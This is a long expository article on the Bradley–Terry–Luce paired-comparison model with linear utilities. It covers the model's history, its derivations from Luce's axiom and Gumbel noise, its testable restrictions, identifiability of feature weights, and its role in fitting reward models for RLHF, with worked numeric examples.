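# The Bradley–Terry–Luce choice model with linear utilities: how it learns preferences from comparisons, and what it cannot represent

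## Learning what people want from choices between two options

The Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model is a statistical model of how people choose between two options. Each option has a utility, a number representing how much a person values it, and the probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the difference between their utilities. Given a record of choices, a statistician can estimate the utilities. Researchers have used the model to rank chess players and compare foods in tasting trials, and a closely related model to forecast demand for a new railway. BTL is also the usual choice model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train large language models (LLMs) on people's judgements of the models' answers.

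Much of the theory concerns the special case where an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features. For someone choosing a flat, the features might be the rent and the distance from work. The weights express how much each feature matters to that person, and learning the person's preferences means estimating the weights.

### Why comparisons, and why probabilities

A rating between 0 and 100 can carry far more information than a choice between two options, which yields at most one bit, and we can work out a comparison from any two ratings. But people use scales differently. Two judges who like an option equally may rate it 70 and 50, and a single judge may grow harsher over an afternoon.

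Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how much this matters. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 workers each. Some workers, chosen at random, typed a number for each item, while the others saw items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. They then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparing and 46% for scoring, and the median worker took 84 seconds to compare and 305 to score. Evidently people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting. The gaps in error rate were much smaller in the two tasks closest to preference, where there was no right answer and "error" meant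 disagreement among workers. The rates were 29% for comparing and 31% for scoring when workers rated advertising taglines, and 22% and 27% when they judged the relevance of search results.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on matters of taste in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had the same experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. However, the comparisons gave an order in arbitrary units and could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, so Zhao and colleagues used some of the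 ratings to fix a common scale.

Comparisons are steadier than ratings, then, but they are not steady. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that one observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. The same thing happens with the answers of chatbots. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two replies to their own past queries, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Where they had first called one reply "much better" the figure was 74%, and where they had called it "slightly better" it was 59%. (The scale also allowed "about the same", so a changed answer was not always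 a full reversal.)

A probabilistic rule can account for inconsistent choices, whereas a single reversal contradicts a rule that people always pick the option with the higher utility. The inconsistency also helps in estimating how far apart the options are. If people choose A over C 95 times in 100 but B over C only 55 times in 100, the frequencies indicate that both A and B have higher utility than C, and that A is further above C than B is.

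### The choice rule and the linear utility

Write x for the situation, which for a language model is the prompt, and a and b for the two options. Let u(x, a) be the utility of a in that situation. The BTL model is the rule

P(a chosen over b | x) = σ(u(x, a) − u(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is about 0.73, and σ(3) is about 0.95. The two options' probabilities add up to one because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). If the options have equal utilities, each has a probability of 0.5. As the gap between their utilities grows, the probability of choosing the option with the higher utility approaches 1 but never reaches it.

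The log-odds of an outcome with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Taking log-odds undoes the logistic function, so in the BTL model the log-odds of choosing a over b are u(x, a) − u(x, b). Each unit increase in this difference therefore multiplies the odds of choosing a by e, about 2.7.

So far u can be any function. To make it linear, one needs a feature map φ, a function that takes the situation and an option and returns a list of numbers φ(x, y), and a list of weights w of the same length. The utility is then

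u(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

and the choice rule becomes σ(w · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))). Only the feature difference φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) enters, because whatever the two options share cancels. "Linear" here means linear in φ. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the prompt and the answer.

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that answers to a question differ in two features, correctness and brevity, each scored in points, and that a reader has weights w = (1, 0.5). Four answers might look like this:

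| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 4.0 |

A is one point more correct than B and one point less brief. Its utility is higher by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the reader picks A over B with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. A's utility is higher than C's by 1, which raises the probability to 0.73. D is as correct as A and briefer, so a reader who likes both qualities has no reason to prefer A. Yet the model gives this reader only a 62% chance of choosing D over A, because D's utility is also higher by 0.5. That is the same probability as for A over B, even though only the choice between A and B requires a trade-off.

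### Where the model came from

Several fields arrived at the rule separately. Thurstone, who studied how people compare handwriting specimens and lifted weights, assumed that each item produces a fluctuating impression and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger. He assumed the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, which gives a curve very close to the logistic one. In the same years, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had played each other more often than others. He gave each player an unknown strength and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable (Glickman, 2013, *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*).

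The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 with food tasting in mind, unaware that Zermelo had proposed it earlier. In a later survey, *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recommends the method for cases where no natural measuring scale exists, and adds that tasters tire less when they face only a few samples at a time. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength π and set the probability of choosing a over b at π_a / (π_a + π_b). With u = log π, this is the logistic rule above. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) credits them with a step that Zermelo missed, taking the logarithm of strength so that differences have a constant meaning. The psychologist Duncan Luce, the L in BTL, derived the same form from an axiom about choice in 1959. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley-Terry model*, A. Springall made log-strength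 a weighted sum of measured variables in 1973, which is a linear utility.

Economists know the model through Daniel McFadden, whose 1974 "conditional logit" extends it to any number of options. His formula agrees with the psychologists' formula, but he interpreted the randomness differently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists took choice itself to be random. McFadden assumed that each person always chooses the best option, and attributed the randomness to facts about people and options that the analyst cannot see. Either interpretation leads to the logistic form under a suitable assumption about the noise.

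McFadden also tested the approach by forecasting use of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before it opened. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls that an official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, the model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the success was partly luck, since the model overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. Such a model can therefore predict a total well even when it misestimates how much people care about things such as walking distance.

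### Reward learning for language models

RLHF uses the same method to train LLMs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they sample two answers to each prompt, and a person records which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable under the BTL formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the LLM so that its answers get higher rewards.

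Some developers collect more than one comparison per prompt. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, labellers ranked several answers to each prompt, and the training procedure split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four answers supplied six comparisons. With either method, the reward model replaces the labellers in the final step. It scores answers that no labeller has read, so errors in its scores lead to errors in what the LLM learns to do.

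A reward network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its last hidden layer. The final layer then computes a linear utility by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) take φ to be the pretrained network with its last layer removed, and w to be the weights of a new last layer. If the rest of the network stays frozen, reward learning is exactly the linear BTL model. In practice, training usually changes the other layers too. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's training can change φ, and that they hold φ fixed to keep the analysis simple. Their theorems thus describe a simplified version of real training, with the features fixed before any preference data is used.

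Fixed features can also be human-readable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an LLM proposed criteria that seemed to explain people's choices, and the researchers reduced these to a dozen features, including the relevance of the remembered facts and whether the reply made unwarranted assumptions about the user. They then fit the weights by logistic regression on 291 clear-cut choices. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people outside the training data, compared with 59.6% for an LLM that simply judged which reply was better. A small linear model with well-chosen features can evidently compete with an LLM judge, at least on a narrow question and a small set of clear preferences.

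### Three separate restrictions

Critics and defenders of the linear BTL model are often talking about different parts of it. The model combines three restrictions, and each can fail while the other two hold.

One restriction is that utility is linear in the chosen features. A reader might value brevity only to the extent that an answer is correct, so that a short wrong answer is no better than a long wrong one. No pair of weights on correctness and brevity describes this reader, because the value of brevity depends on correctness. Adding the product of the two as a third feature solves the problem. Failures of linearity come from the choice of features φ, and a network that learns its own features has much more flexibility to avoid them.

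The model also assumes that each option has one scalar score, which stays the same whatever the option is compared with. Suppose a reader ignores a one-point difference in correctness and takes the briefer answer, but lets a two-point difference decide. If answer A is one point more correct than B, B is one point more correct than C, and each is longer than the next, this reader prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C. No three scores can match these preferences, so no feature map that describes answers one at a time will help, however large the network that computes it.

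Finally, the standard fit uses the same w for everyone. A reader with weights (0.5, 1) prefers C to A, while the reader above prefers A to C, even though the linear BTL model fits each of them perfectly. When the method was new, Thurstone already thought it safe to pool judges only if the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular elements of the specimen. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, with ten comparisons per diet for each taster. The first taster chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. A statistical test on the combined counts of 8, 12 and 10 finds no significant difference between the diets, though the tasters plainly disagreed about the first one.

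## Where the logistic choice rule comes from

Many S-shaped curves could turn a difference in utility into a probability, but two arguments lead to the logistic curve. Luce started from a condition on choice probabilities and assumed nothing about what happens in a person's mind. Economists usually start from utilities with random noise added. Both arguments hold the situation x fixed, so u(a) is short for u(x, a).

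### Luce's choice axiom

Write P(a, M) for the probability that a person chooses a from a menu M, the set of options on offer. Luce's choice axiom relates M to any smaller menu S inside it that also contains a:

P(a, M) = P(a, S) × P(S, M),

where P(S, M) is the probability that the choice from M is one of the options in S. Someone in a restaurant might first settle on fish and then pick a fish dish. Under the axiom, each fish dish then has the same probability as if the restaurant served nothing but fish.

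Let S contain just a and b. The axiom holds for each of them, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(S, M):

P(a, M) / P(b, M) = P(a, {a, b}) / P(b, {a, b}).

The odds between a and b are therefore the same on every menu that contains both. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Now let T be the menu of all the options under study, and give each option the strength v(y) = P(y, T), which has to be positive. Setting M = T in the axiom and rearranging gives

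P(a, S) = v(a) / (the sum of v(y) over all y in S).

In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its strength, v. With two options, the probability of choosing a over b is v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)), which is Bradley and Terry's formula. If we define utility as u = log v, this becomes the logistic rule, where the probability is the logistic function of u(a) − u(b).

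The answers A, B and C have utilities 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5, so their strengths are in the ratio 2.72 : 1.65 : 1. Shown all three, a reader picks A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.31. Adding D, with utility 4.0, lowers these probabilities to 0.28 and 0.17, but the odds of A against B stay at 1.65.

Multiplying every strength by the same number changes none of the probabilities, and neither does adding a constant to every utility. Utilities learned from choices therefore have no natural zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that, in practice, a reward model's scores show which answer people prefer but give no threshold above which an answer is good enough.

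The axiom is a strong assumption, and Luce did not offer it as the correct theory of choice. Decision Science News describes it as a deliberately simple theory with many testable consequences. Even the assumption that strengths are positive causes some trouble, because it gives every option some chance of being chosen. Horan observes in *Extended Luce Rules* that real datasets almost always include options that nobody chooses.

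### Adding noise to the utilities

The other derivation keeps Thurstone's fluctuating impressions but changes their distribution. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Lecture Notes 11*, set out McFadden's version. The person assigns option y the value u(y) + ε(y) and picks the option with the highest value. The noise terms ε are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value or double exponential distribution:

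P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)).

The calculation is easiest to follow as a race. A Gumbel variable is −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. Option a wins when u(a) − log Y_a is greater than u(b) − log Y_b. Taking exponentials and rearranging, this happens when Y_a / v(a) is less than Y_b / v(b). Dividing the waiting time by v(a) speeds it up by that factor, so each option is like an alarm that goes off at a rate equal to its strength, and the person chooses whichever goes off first. At time t, alarm a goes off with density v(a)e^(−v(a)t), and alarm b is still silent with probability e^(−v(b)t). Multiplying these and integrating over all times gives

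P(a chosen over b) = ∫ v(a) e^(−(v(a) + v(b))t) dt = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

This is Luce's formula again, so the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. With more than two options, the same integral gives Luce's rule, a result that Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits to Holman and Marley.

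Yellott shows that if the noise terms are independent and share a common distribution, only the Gumbel distribution agrees with Luce's axiom once people choose from triples as well as pairs. Pairs alone don't require it, because the model only needs the difference between two noise terms to be logistic, and other distributions also achieve this. The independence assumption matters because a good mood that raises the value of every option equally would make the noise terms dependent, but it cancels out of every comparison, so we cannot detect it from choices.

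Yellott also derives the Gumbel from a much weaker condition than Luce's. Suppose someone can take one drink from a tray holding a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk. If the tray instead held ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should stay the same. Among models where each option's noise is independent and has the same distribution, only the Gumbel guarantees this for trays of every size. The highest of ten Gumbel draws is higher on average than a single draw but varies just as much. The highest of ten normal draws varies less, so with normal noise a bigger tray would favour the drink the person already likes most.

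### Thurstone's normal curve

With Thurstone's normal noise, the difference between two noise terms is also normal, so the choice probability is Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k sets the scale. Statisticians call this the probit model and the logistic version the logit model.

Scaled to match with k = 1.7, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. The table gives the probability that a person picks the option with the lower utility.

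| Utility difference | Logistic | Normal, k = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 0.002% |

SAS Institute's *The PROBIT Procedure* (1999) gives the rule of thumb that, for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, switching between the logistic and normal models mostly rescales the estimates. The models differ more in the tails. At a utility difference of 7, the logistic model predicts that the lower-utility option will be chosen about once in 1,100 choices, and the normal model about once in 50,000. A careless click on an easy pair therefore distorts a logistic fit much less than a normal one.

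The tails also affect how strong a near-unanimous preference appears. If a person picks a over b 999 times in 1,000, the utility difference is 6.9 on the logistic curve and 5.3 on the matched normal curve. The gap comes entirely from the assumed noise.

### For pairs, log-odds add up

RLHF data often consist only of pairs, and Luce's axiom places no restriction on such data. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, the axiom relates choices from a menu to choices from smaller menus inside it, and the smaller menus inside a pair contain only one option each. The BTL model does restrict how the probabilities for different pairs relate to each other.

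Since the log-odds of a over b are u(a) − u(b), they add along a chain:

log-odds(a over c) = log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c).

If the log-odds of A over B and of B over C are both 0.5, then the log-odds of A over C must be 1, which is a probability of 0.73. Anyone who knows the first two log-odds can predict the third without knowing any utilities.

The converse also holds. If the log-odds add for every three options, we can pick a reference option r and let u(y) be the log-odds of y over r. The log-odds of a over b are then the log-odds of a over r plus those of r over b, or u(a) − u(b). So additivity is the only testable restriction the model places on pairwise choices before we assume anything about features. If it fails for any three options, no scores can reproduce the choice probabilities.

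There is an equivalent condition that needs no logarithms. For any three options,

P(a over b) × P(b over c) × P(c over a) = P(b over a) × P(c over b) × P(a over c).

For A, B and C both sides equal 0.104. A person whose choices vary will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The model allows this cycle but makes the reverse cycle equally likely.

Four options make six pairs, but the model has only three free utility differences to match the six probabilities, which leaves three restrictions to test. With two options, there is one probability and one utility difference, so there is nothing to test. More generally, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that Luce's rule fits a dataset exactly when the product of choice probabilities around every cycle of overlapping menus is the same in both directions. If each prompt comes with a single pair of answers and no answer appears twice, there are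 no cycles. Whatever the choice probabilities are, some set of scores will then match them, so a perfect match is no evidence for the logistic rule. Requiring the scores to come from shared features and weights brings restrictions back.

Choices from menus of different sizes can test Luce's rule when choices from pairs alone do not. In one of Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's examples, an experimenter compares each of a, b and c with d, and separately lets people choose from {a, b, c}, but never offers a and b as a pair. If people choose a over d more often than they choose b over d, but pick b more often than a from the menu of three, Luce's rule is false.

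A good fit to additivity is weak evidence for the logistic model over its close relatives, though a large failure of additivity counts against all of them. The normal model has its own version of additivity, in which the scaled differences add instead of the log-odds. Yellott also discusses a threshold model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. Each option has a threshold, lower for better-liked options, and the animal's level of excitation varies at random. If the excitation passes only one threshold, the animal chooses that option; if it passes both, the animal chooses at random; and if it passes neither, the process starts again. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.62, and B beats C equally often. The probability that A beats C is then 0.731 in the logistic model, 0.734 in the normal model and 0.715 in Dawkins's. Separating the first two figures would take more than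 100,000 comparisons of A with C. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's large collection of paired choices very well.

The logistic and normal models both imply strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. This is because the utility difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, neither of which is negative. The condition holds for any model in which the choice probability rises with the difference between two scores, so changing the curve cannot account for a violation. It is much weaker than additivity. If A beat C with probability 0.65 instead of 0.73, strong stochastic transitivity would hold but additivity would fail. People violate strong stochastic transitivity in some experiments, as does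 the reader who ignores one-point differences in correctness but not two-point ones.

### Rankings of several options

The rule extends to rankings if one treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best answer from the full menu, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of ranking A first, B second and C third is

v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C)) × v(B) / (v(B) + v(C)) = 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.32.

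This is the Plackett–Luce model. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, notes that econometricians call it the rank-ordered or exploded logit. It has the same random-utility interpretation: each option's utility gets one Gumbel term added to it, and the options are ranked by their totals. The probability that A ranks above B is still σ(u(A) − u(B)), however many other options are in the ranking. But the pairs within a ranking are not independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, whereas three separate comparisons could form a cycle.

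The probability of a ranking also depends on whether the labeller starts with the best answer or the worst. Under Plackett–Luce, where the labeller picks the best answer first, the order B, A, C has a probability of 0.22. If the labeller instead removes the worst answer first, following the same rule with the utilities reversed, that order has a probability of 0.19, even though the probabilities for pairs compared separately are unchanged. A developer who fits Plackett–Luce is therefore making an assumption about how labellers rank answers as well as which answers they prefer.

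### What the noise stands for

The formula is the same whatever makes the choices vary. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, mention that a person's preferences may be truly random or that eliciting them may introduce errors. Koyejo, like McFadden, attributes the noise to factors the analyst does not observe. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes a distribution of tastes, with a tipping point at which people switch from one option to another as costs change. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that logistic choice can also come from the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide, or from rational inattention, in which people gather only as much information as seems worth the effort.

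The explanation affects how the result should be used. Suppose a reader picks C over A 27 times in 100. If those choices are mistakes, a chatbot should always supply A. If the reader was in a hurry those times and wanted something shorter, the chatbot should sometimes supply C, and the developer should add a feature for whether the reader is in a hurry. One cannot tell from the comparisons alone which explanation is right.

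Choice probabilities also cannot separate the size of the noise from the size of the utilities. If the Gumbel noise has scale s, the choice rule is σ((u(a) − u(b)) / s). Li and Xu point out that multiplying the weights and s by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Usually s is set to 1, so utilities are measured in units of the noise scale. A large fitted utility difference therefore means that the preference is large compared with the noise, but the preference may be strong, or weak with very little noise.

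Using the model to measure how much people care therefore requires the further assumption that the utility a person derives from one item over another is a function of how often they choose it. Koyejo states this as the main assumption of choice modelling.

There is a reasonable case for inferring the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one option over another. People confuse things that are close together more often than things that are far apart, and Thurstone built a scale of sensation on that fact. If the noise consists of many small influences that are about equally large for every pair, an option that is nearly always chosen despite them must be strongly preferred. In repeated judgements of chatbot replies, "much better" verdicts were more stable than "slightly better" ones, which is some direct evidence for the inference. And where the log-odds of choosing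 A over B and B over C add up to the log-odds of choosing A over C, utility differences at least behave like distances along a line, which arbitrary numbers would not do.

Log-odds can misstate how much a person cares about a difference, because some differences are easier to see than others. A reader of medical answers who likes the serial comma might pick an answer with serial commas over the same answer without them 95 times in 100. The same reader might pick a more accurate answer over the plain one only 73 times in 100, because the plain answer's error is hard to spot. The log-odds are 2.9 for the commas and 1.0 for the accuracy, so by the model's measure the reader cares almost three times as much about commas as about accuracy.

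Additivity may not expose the mistake. The model predicts that the reader will choose the answer with commas over the more accurate one 88% of the time. If the reader mostly chose accuracy, the triangle condition would fail. But the error may be just as hard to spot in this comparison as in the others, and if it is, the reader may well choose the commas at the predicted rate. The condition would then hold, even though the reader would give up every comma to avoid a wrong dose. Additive log-odds can establish that the scores predict choices under the conditions in which people made them, but not that the scores measure what people would want if they noticed everything that mattered to them.

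The objection seems decisive against reading choice frequency as strength of preference in general, though the reading may be a fair approximation when all the pairs are about equally hard to judge. One response is to stop assuming equal noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that learns a distribution of ratings for each answer, whose spread can differ between answers. The model improved accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. However, those benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better answer, which it can do well without measuring how much better that answer is.

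Comparing people raises the same problem. In the drift-diffusion model, a cautious person waits for more evidence before deciding, and so chooses more consistently than a hastier person with the same preferences. If we fit the model to each person separately with s = 1, the cautious person's estimated utilities are further apart, as though that person cared more about everything.

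## Why only differences between features matter

In the linear BTL model, the log-odds of choosing a over b depend only on the feature difference, because the same weights multiply both feature vectors:

w · φ(x, a) − w · φ(x, b) = w · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)).

The answers A, B and C have features (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) for correctness and brevity, so A differs from B by (1, −1), and B differs from C by the same amount. The model therefore gives the reader with weights (1, 0.5) the same probability, 0.62, of picking A over B as of picking B over C. This is also the probability that the reader picks the first of any other two answers that differ by (1, −1), however good or bad the two answers are.

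Bower and Balzano (2020) show in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* that finding the maximum likelihood weights amounts to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. For each comparison, the outcome is whether the first item was chosen over the second, and the numbers are the differences between their features.

### Utilities without a zero

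Utilities have no natural zero, so analysts have to choose one by convention. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) sets one competitor's score to zero, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero. Developers of reward models often shift the rewards to average zero (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

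None of these conventions shows whether an answer is good. A labeller who finds two answers harmful and picks the less harmful one leaves the same record as a labeller who finds both excellent and picks the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a reward is therefore not the probability that an answer is correct. A developer who wants to block answers below some safety threshold also needs to convert rewards into calibrated probabilities, which requires another kind of data, such as judgments of single answers. Alternatively, the developer could let labellers choose no answer at all, and so learn which answers people prefer to no answer.

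### Features of the prompt

Suppose we add a feature that equals 1 if the prompt is a medical question and 0 otherwise. Both answers to a prompt have the same value for this feature, so the difference is always 0 and the feature's weight cannot affect any choice.

But people may well care more about correctness when the question is medical. To represent this, we can add a feature that is the product of the medical feature and correctness. If this feature has a weight of 1, a point of correctness adds 2 to the utility of an answer to a medical question and 1 to the utility of any other answer. The reader then picks A over B with probability 0.82 on medical questions and 0.62 on others. A prompt can influence choices in the linear model only through features like this one, which combine the prompt with the answer.

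Economists face the same problem when they study how income affects commuters' choice of transport. A commuter's income is the same whether they drive or take the bus or the train, so a single income weight would cancel. According to the manual for the statistics software Stata, McFadden's model instead has a separate weight for each alternative except one. With three alternatives there are two income weights, which might represent how income changes the utility of driving relative to the bus, and of the train relative to the bus.

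Some circumstances of a comparison don't cancel, because they favour one side. Yan's main example is home advantage in sport. The log-odds that the home team wins are the difference between the teams' scores plus a constant γ, so with γ = 0.5 the home team wins 62% of matches against equally strong teams. For chatbot answers, the equivalent might be a feature that is 1 for the answer on the left and 0 for the answer on the right.

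In Yan's simulations, ignoring home advantage led to errors in the estimated scores that grew rapidly with γ and did not shrink with more competitors. But the lower-numbered competitor in each pair always had the advantage, so some competitors had it in nearly all their matches and others almost never. A developer can avoid most of this problem by showing the two answers in random order, so that no answer benefits systematically.

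### Scores for different prompts

If labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, we can add a different constant to the utilities for each prompt without changing any prediction. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, and show that equivalent reward functions give the same choice probabilities. Suppose labellers only compare poems with poems and programs with programs. One reward model might give a certain poem a 4 and a certain program a 2, while another gives them 4 and 52, and both could fit the data equally well.

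The training loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so it does not penalize the network for scoring all poems too high relative to programs. This is easy to forget because the scores look as if they were on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that reward learning for LLMs requires one reward model for all pairs of prompts and responses, so the same network scores both poems and programs.

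Often this does no harm. An LLM chooses among answers to a single prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal LLM in the final stage of RLHF. Comparing two LLMs by their average reward on the same prompts is also safe, because the constants cancel again. They don't cancel across different prompts, so it is unsafe to compare LLMs that answered different prompts, or to collect answers to different prompts and keep only those that score above 3.

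If the prompts share features and utility is w · φ(x, y), with no extra constant for each prompt, then weights learned by comparing poems with poems and programs with programs also predict how people would choose between a poem and a program. These predictions depend on there being no such constant, which comparisons within a prompt cannot test.

The other solution is to compare answers to different prompts directly. A feature of the prompt alone then no longer cancels, so its weight can be estimated. Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to this case. However, it is hard to decide what to ask labellers. A labeller who sees a good answer to an easy question and a fair answer to a hard one might choose the first as more useful or the second as more impressive, and the constants would mean something different in each case.

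### Which weights the comparisons determine

Weights are identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would reveal them. Suppose a developer collects comparisons only among A, B and C. Each pair differs by (1, −1) or twice that, so the only fact about the weights that affects the choices is w · (1, −1), the weight on correctness minus the weight on brevity. For the reader with weights (1, 0.5) this is 0.5. Many other weights have the same difference:

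| Weights (correctness, brevity) | A over B | B over C | A over C | D over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (10.5, 10) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| (0, −0.5) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

These weights describe very different readers. The second is indifferent to brevity, the third cares strongly about both correctness and brevity, and the last ignores correctness and likes long answers. Comparisons among A, B and C could not distinguish these readers, however many we collected.

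Comparing D with A determines both weights. D is one point briefer and equally correct, so the log-odds of choosing D over A equal the weight on brevity. If people choose D 62% of the time, that weight is 0.5, and the weight on correctness must be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

To identify every weight, the feature differences of the compared pairs must span the whole feature space, meaning that any list of numbers of the right length can be built by adding multiples of those differences. Bower and Balzano prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a broader model, in which people may consider only some of the features in each comparison. The linear BTL model is the case where people consider all of them. With two features, the condition requires at least two pairs whose differences are not multiples of each other. If a network's last hidden layer has 4,096 numbers, identifying every weight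 in a new final layer requires at least 4,096 pairs.

Li and Xu give an equivalent test that applies to the options instead of the pairs. Two options belong to the same group if a chain of comparisons connects them. The weights are identifiable unless some weighted sum of the features is constant within each group. Correctness plus brevity is 4 for A, B and C, so comparisons among them can't identify the weights. The sum is 5 for D, so adding a comparison between D and any of the others makes the weights identifiable.

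Comparisons can determine the weights even when none of them links one group of options to another. In one of Li and Xu's examples, four options have features (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and people compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Subtracting the first from the second gives (1, 1), and subtracting the third from the fourth gives (1, −1). These two differences are enough to determine both weights, and therefore to predict choices between options from different pairs. If each option had its own free score instead of features, we could learn nothing about one pair from comparisons in the other. RLHF data with one pair of answers per prompt consist entirely of separate groups like these, but can still identify the weights because they are the same for every prompt.

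Yan points out that if a model has both features and a free score for each option, the weights on the features are not identifiable. For example, we could explain choices among A, B, C and D equally well by weights of (1, 0.5) and free scores of zero, or by weights of zero and free scores of 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 4. Li and Xu describe a way to make the weights identifiable by requiring the free scores to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with each feature. The model then attributes to the features everything they can explain. This is a sensible convention, but a weight on brevity would then include the effect of any unmeasured quality that tends to accompany brevity.

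A convention should fix only what the data can't determine. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero to make them identifiable. When each option has its own weight, equal to its score, this only sets the zero point of the scores. But when the features are correctness and brevity, it rules out our reader's true weights, which sum to 1.5. Adding a feature that equals 1 for every answer solves this. Its weight cancels in every comparison, so setting it to −1.5 brings the sum to zero without changing any comparison.

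Comparisons can determine many predictions even when some weights remain unknown. A model fitted only to comparisons among A, B and C can correctly predict the choice between A and a very short, entirely wrong answer with features (0, 4). A's features minus this answer's are (3, −3), and all the weights in the table give the same probability, 0.82, that the reader picks A. In general, we can predict a new comparison if its feature difference is a linear combination of the feature differences in earlier comparisons.

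### Preference and noise

Even unlimited data that satisfy the spanning condition determine the weights only relative to the noise in a reader's choices. A reader with fitted weights (2, 1) may care twice as much about each feature as a reader with weights (1, 0.5), or may care equally and choose more consistently.

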